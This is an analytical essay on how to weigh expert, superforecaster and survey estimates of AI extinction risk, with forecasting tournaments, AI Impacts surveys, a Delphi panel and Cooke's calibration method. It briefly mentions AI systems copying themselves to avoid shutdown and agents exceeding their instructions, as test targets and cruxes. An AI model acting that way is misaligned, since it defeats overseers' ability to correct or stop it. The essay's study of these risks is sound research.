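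Later surveys found a smaller gap between economists and natural scientists. In 2015, Peter Howard and Derek Sylvan reported that economists who had published on climate change expected an average loss of about 10% from the same amount of warming. A 2019 study by the economist Robert Pindyck estimated nearly twice as much damage per tonne of carbon dioxide from climate scientists' answers as from economists'. Economists seem to have moved towards the natural scientists, but the trend is only approximate because the surveys asked different people and partly different questions.

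This is a good reason not to treat economists' low estimates of damage as settled when the harm would come through a process they don't study. But it doesn't show that the natural scientists were right in 1994. There were only five of them, and one declined to put figures on the damage. They knew more than the economists about ice and ecosystems but less about how farmers and firms adapt. It will also be decades before anyone can check the estimates against the economy of 2090.

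The comparison with AI is weaker still. Climate scientists already agreed on much of the basic physics and had temperature records to test their models against. AI researchers disagree about whether advanced systems would seek power at all, and they have no record of past catastrophes caused by AI. Nordhaus's respondents were also estimating a loss of income, which economists know how to measure, rather than the chance that everyone dies.

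Other precedents favor the economists. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who expected population growth to make resources scarce, bet the economist Julian Simon that the inflation-adjusted prices of five metals would rise over the next ten years. They fell, and Simon won. Anyone who uses Nordhaus's survey as evidence that economists underrate the danger from AI should explain why Simon's win isn't equally good evidence that scientists overrate it.

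## Weigh experts' stated probabilities of catastrophe

Jones and the other economists who model AI's dangers have to take the probability of a catastrophe from somebody else. The L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. He posted this figure on X during a public dispute, and one person's estimate is weak evidence. Tournaments, surveys and panels gather many such estimates under set conditions.

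### Four months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI and other threats to humanity. Participants made forecasts alone, then in teams within their own group, then in mixed teams, and had incentives to share their best arguments. The table shows median forecasts, and its expert figures cover only the AI specialists.

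| Probability by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction (fewer than 5,000 survivors) | 3% | 0.38% |

The two groups barely moved towards each other in four months of discussion. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think that participants mostly looked for support for what they already believed, since nobody's forecast for 2100 could be proved wrong for a long time. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. That alone is weak evidence of bias, because someone who expects the danger to come from much more capable systems would answer the same way. But the same people also overestimated how high other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk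 would be, which is harder to explain without bias.

### What the two sides disagree about

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and concentrated on AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes this *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. Eleven participants were worried about AI and eleven were sceptical. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by other people in the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

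| Median answer at the end | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force that shapes the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| AI causes at least one of several very bad outcomes within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The worried group had started at 25% and the sceptics at 0.10%. Their small convergence came partly from outside events rather than argument. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

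"Existential catastrophe" here meant only extinction, or a collapse in which world output stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years. A permanent worldwide tyranny over billions of people would not count, so neither 20% nor 0.12% is a full estimate of p(doom).

The sceptics expect AI to become very capable. Compared with the worried group, though, they expect it to take much longer to far surpass people at everything, think fewer systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, and expect society to respond better. They also think killing everyone would remain difficult. They started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the arrival of humans on most continents, which often wiped out the large mammals there. The worried group also put more trust in theoretical arguments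 with several steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated.

The participants looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only slightly, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

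An example from the project helps explain why. A sceptic puts the risk at 1% and the chance of some alarming event by 2030 at 20%. She would raise her estimate to 3.4% if the event happened and lower it to 0.4% if it didn't. (Weighted by their probabilities, the two must average 1%, or she should change her estimate now.) Even after the alarming event, her estimate would be far below 20%.

AI's near-term economic effects turned out to be weak cruxes, so neither the worried group nor the sceptics would change their estimates of extinction risk much because of the payroll data on junior hiring, whatever those data show.

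### Surveys of AI researchers

Both projects chose their participants, and the collaboration chose them for their disagreement. Surveys can reach the wider field. In 1972, Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists in what may be the earliest survey with a question about AI takeover. Müller and Bostrom (2016) report in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that, of those who answered that question, about half called the risk negligible and most of the rest called it substantial.

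Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013. Assuming that AI would one day do most jobs as well as a typical person, respondents put the chance that the long-run result would be an existential catastrophe at 18% on average. People who had attended two conferences on human-level AI in Oxford averaged 24%, and the most-cited AI authors averaged 8%. The conference-goers supplied a large share of the answers because 65% of them replied, compared with 29% of the most-cited authors. Weighting the four groups equally would lower the average to 14%.

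AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has avoided this problem since 2016 by writing to everyone who recently published at leading machine-learning conferences. In the table below, *high-level machine intelligence* means unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. *Full automation of labour* means they can do the same for every occupation. The years are when the respondents' combined forecast reaches a 50% chance.

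| Year of survey | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labour | Gap | Median chance of extinction or similar disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years | Not asked in this form |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 5% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 5% |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years | 10% |

AI Impacts published the 2024 results only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on them, gives an average of 18.3% alongside the median of 10%. These figures can't be compared with the tournament's 3%, because AI Impacts set no deadline in its general question and asked about both extinction and any equally permanent and severe loss of human power.

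The median has doubled since 2023, but answers changed less than that suggests. People favour round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median jumps from one to the other when the share who answer 10% or more passes half. In 2023 that share was between 38% and 51%, depending on the question's wording. In 2024 it was 51% across all wordings combined, a rise of at most 13 points.

The wording of the question has a large effect on experts' answers. In 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues gave different versions to randomly chosen groups of respondents, as reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5% when the question asked about AI advances in general, but 10% when it specified people's inability to control AI as the cause. A catastrophe from one cause can't be more likely than a catastrophe from any cause. The specific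 version probably drew higher answers because it brought a vivid story to mind.

The dates in the table have the same weakness. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, yet researchers' forecasts for the two are decades apart. This gap is not evidence that AI researchers expect diffusion to be slow, because the definitions of both events included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." Sarma and colleagues at RAND nonetheless explain the gap by saying that full automation "requires not just capability but also economic deployment".

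Grace and colleagues don't know why respondents expected full automation to come later than high-level machine intelligence. Before answering about full automation, respondents had to consider particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and think of one that machines would take over last, which may have made the obstacles more vivid. The form of the answer also mattered. People who named the year when the chance of high-level machine intelligence would reach 50% put it 17 years away, while the answers of people who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34 years. If changes like these can move researchers' dates by decades, their probabilities of extinction are unlikely to be much more stable.

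About 10% of the 19,874 people invited in 2024 replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of the replies. It thinks the sample probably has too few researchers from leading AI companies, which now publish less. The answers date from December 2024, before most of the systems and incidents that people now argue about, so opinion may have shifted. In that survey, 34% of respondents preferred slower AI progress and 34% preferred faster. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a different survey of AI researchers, in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems.

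A high stated probability also doesn't mean that a researcher often thinks about extinction. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when answering an open-ended question.

### A panel of risk specialists

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, consulted 272 specialists in AI's risks through a *Delphi study*, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts assessed the risks in their own areas from a list of 24. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause by 2030.

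On average, the panel estimated a 21.5% chance of a catastrophe from AI with dangerous capabilities if governments and companies take no further precautions. Its average estimate was 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, and at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With cost-effective precautions, its average estimates for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks were about 12% each.

These figures are so high partly because a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, about 0.3% of a year's US output, counts as a catastrophe. A modest recession could cause a loss that large, and the panel put the chance of catastrophe from inequality and unemployment at 11% even with precautions. Forecasters in earlier tournaments, where a catastrophe required about 800 million deaths, gave probabilities of 0.01–0.35% by 2030. The 21.5% includes far smaller harms than extinction, so it can't be used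 as an estimate of extinction risk.

The 24 figures are also hard to combine. If the risks were independent, with 18 of them at 10% and the others at 5%, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 89%. If the other catastrophes happened only alongside one from dangerous capabilities, the chance would be 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined probability, and they warn readers not to infer that it is high.

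Saeri and colleagues chose specialists because generalists could not tell 24 technical risks apart, but these specialists have no record of accurate forecasts. Each rated only the risks closest to his or her own work. People who volunteer for such a study may also worry more than other experts. Similarly, in Field's survey, respondents who were more familiar with safety terms tended to be more concerned. Saeri and colleagues therefore describe the percentages as summaries of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies. Researchers could partly check the percentages after 2030 by counting which of the catastrophes had happened.

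### Does near-term accuracy show whom to believe?

Events have settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, on subjects from nuclear weapons to renewable energy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and that both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the recent trend would continue. The median of many forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast.

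On AI the groups were not equal. Both underestimated its progress, but the superforecasters did so by more.

| What happened | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
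| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Suppose you trusted the two groups equally in 2022 and want to update on the three benchmark scores. Multiply the first three ratios and you get about 17, so the results favour the experts by 17 to 1. If you use those odds to weight the two median estimates of extinction risk, you get

(17 × 3% + 1 × 0.38%) / 18 = 2.9%.

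Weighting the 3% and 0.38% estimates equally gives a risk of 1.7%. Adding the olympiad raises the odds to about 65 to 1 but barely changes the estimated risk, because a weighted average of the two can't exceed 3%.

The 2.9% depends on treating the three scores as separate pieces of evidence. But language models improved at almost everything at once, so a forecaster who missed one score would probably miss all three. If you count them as a single result with an average ratio of 2.6, the weighted risk falls to 2.3%.

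The experts' better results on AI may also have little to do with judgement. Perhaps specialists tend to expect rapid progress in their own field, and in AI that happened to be right. On climate technology, both groups were too optimistic, and the specialists more so. The specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50.

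A bigger problem is that benchmark scores test only forecasts of capability. In the adversarial collaboration, the worried group and the sceptics gave nearly the same probability of very capable AI by 2100. They disagreed about what goals such AI would have and whether people could stop it, and a mathematics test can't show who is right about either. Among the tournament's participants, accuracy so far had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risks.

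Equal weights are no better justified. The overall tie comes largely from questions on topics such as hydrogen and bioweapons, and it isn't obvious why those should decide how much to trust someone about AI. The result also depends on the method of averaging. With equal weights, the geometric mean of the odds, which many forecasters prefer for small probabilities, gives 1.1% instead of 1.7%. A user should therefore report the two medians separately and treat any figure between them as the result of a choice of weights.

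Waiting won't do much to show whose forecast is better either. If humanity survives to 2100, that will favour the superforecasters' 0.38% probability of extinction over the experts' 3% by only 1.03 to 1 (99.62% ÷ 97%), which is much weaker evidence than any one of the benchmark scores.

### Cooke's test questions

The 17-to-1 calculation weights whole groups by a few results picked afterwards. The mathematician Roger Cooke set out a more careful method in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). Before experts answer the real question, they answer test questions whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn. For each one, they give a middle estimate and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time.

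With 20 test questions, the true answer should fall below the range once, above it once, and nine times in each half of it. Cooke scores calibration by asking how likely a perfectly calibrated expert would be to miss this pattern by at least as much through bad luck. He approximates that as the chance that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds

2*N* Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*),

where *N* is the number of questions, *s* is the share of true answers that fell in each of the four bands and *p* is the share that should have.

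| True answers below the range, in its lower half, in its upper half, above it | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1 |
| 3, 7, 7, 3 | 0.10 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 |

An expert's weight is this score multiplied by a measure of how narrow their ranges are, so experts can't get a high weight just by giving very wide ranges. If all three experts' ranges are equally narrow, the expert in the top row gets about ten times the weight of the expert in the middle row. The overconfident expert in the bottom row gets almost no weight, regardless of his reputation.

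In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017), Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method on questions they had not used to calculate the weights. It beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke was assessing his own method, but that result would be unlikely if the weights made no difference.

An organiser could write test questions about several of the steps towards an AI catastrophe, such as how soon attackers will break a new safeguard or how often agents will exceed their instructions in next year's tests. The organiser might then give a security specialist's answers a high weight on safeguards and a low weight on capability. Saeri and colleagues gave their panel no such test, but a future panel could include one with little extra effort. Nobody can write a test question about whether humanity would recover from losing control of AI, so Kahneman and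 Klein's conditions for trusting an expert aren't met at that step, and the organiser would have to use weights from other questions.

### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not rely on these probabilities at all. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from past fires, and an astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from the sizes and orbits of asteroids. In their view, estimates of AI extinction risk have neither comparable past cases nor an established theory behind them, so they rest only on the forecaster's own judgement.

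A good record on ordinary questions doesn't show that such judgement is reliable, because accuracy about rare events is hard to measure. Suppose one forecaster gives each of many unlikely events a 1% chance, another gives each 0.1%, and none of them happens. It would take about 315 such events to favour the second forecaster by 17 to 1, the same ratio by which the results on three benchmarks favoured the experts.

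Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that before a government restricts what people may do, for example by banning the release of open AI models, it should give them reasons they could examine and accept. They don't think a probability meets that standard if its author can't justify it. They prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates.

Some people who run forecasting tournaments share part of this worry. Shortly before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) conceded in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that such contests are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback is slow and distant outcomes lack good short-term proxies. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, goes further. She told Scripps News, in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, that scientific claims must be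 open to disproof or they resemble religious arguments.

One reply is that a government can't avoid the judgement by refusing to state a number. If it lets a company train a more powerful system, it is acting as if the risk were low enough. Carlsmith would say that an unstated guess is harder to argue with than a stated one. These objections, like Cowen's demand for a formal model, apply equally to low estimates such as the sceptics' 0.12%. Khlaaf's demand is fairer when applied to the separate steps, since researchers can test whether safeguards hold or whether agents try to avoid being shut down.

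How much the unreliability of these estimates matters depends on the decision. With Jones's value of life, spending 1% of one year's GDP on safety is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.008 percentage points. If the spending removed a tenth of the risk, it would be worthwhile even on the sceptics' estimate of 0.12%, because it would lower the risk by 0.012 points. The margin is thin, because the sceptics expect most of the danger to come after many people alive today would have died anyway, and the spending would not be worthwhile for someone who puts the risk at 0.01%. But the worried group and the sceptics could support the same budget, even though their estimates differ more than a hundredfold. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration wrote that a 1% and a 25% chance of most of humanity dying are both "too damn high", so they should lead to the same policy.

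They would find it harder to agree about giving up advanced AI. In Jones's example with γ at 2, people should accept up to a 4.9% chance of extinction in return for much faster growth. The worried group's 20% is well above that limit, while the tournament experts' 3% and the sceptics' 0.12% are below it. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest when a government cites one of these numbers to justify a ban or a long pause, because an equally respectable panel's estimate would have supported the opposite decision.
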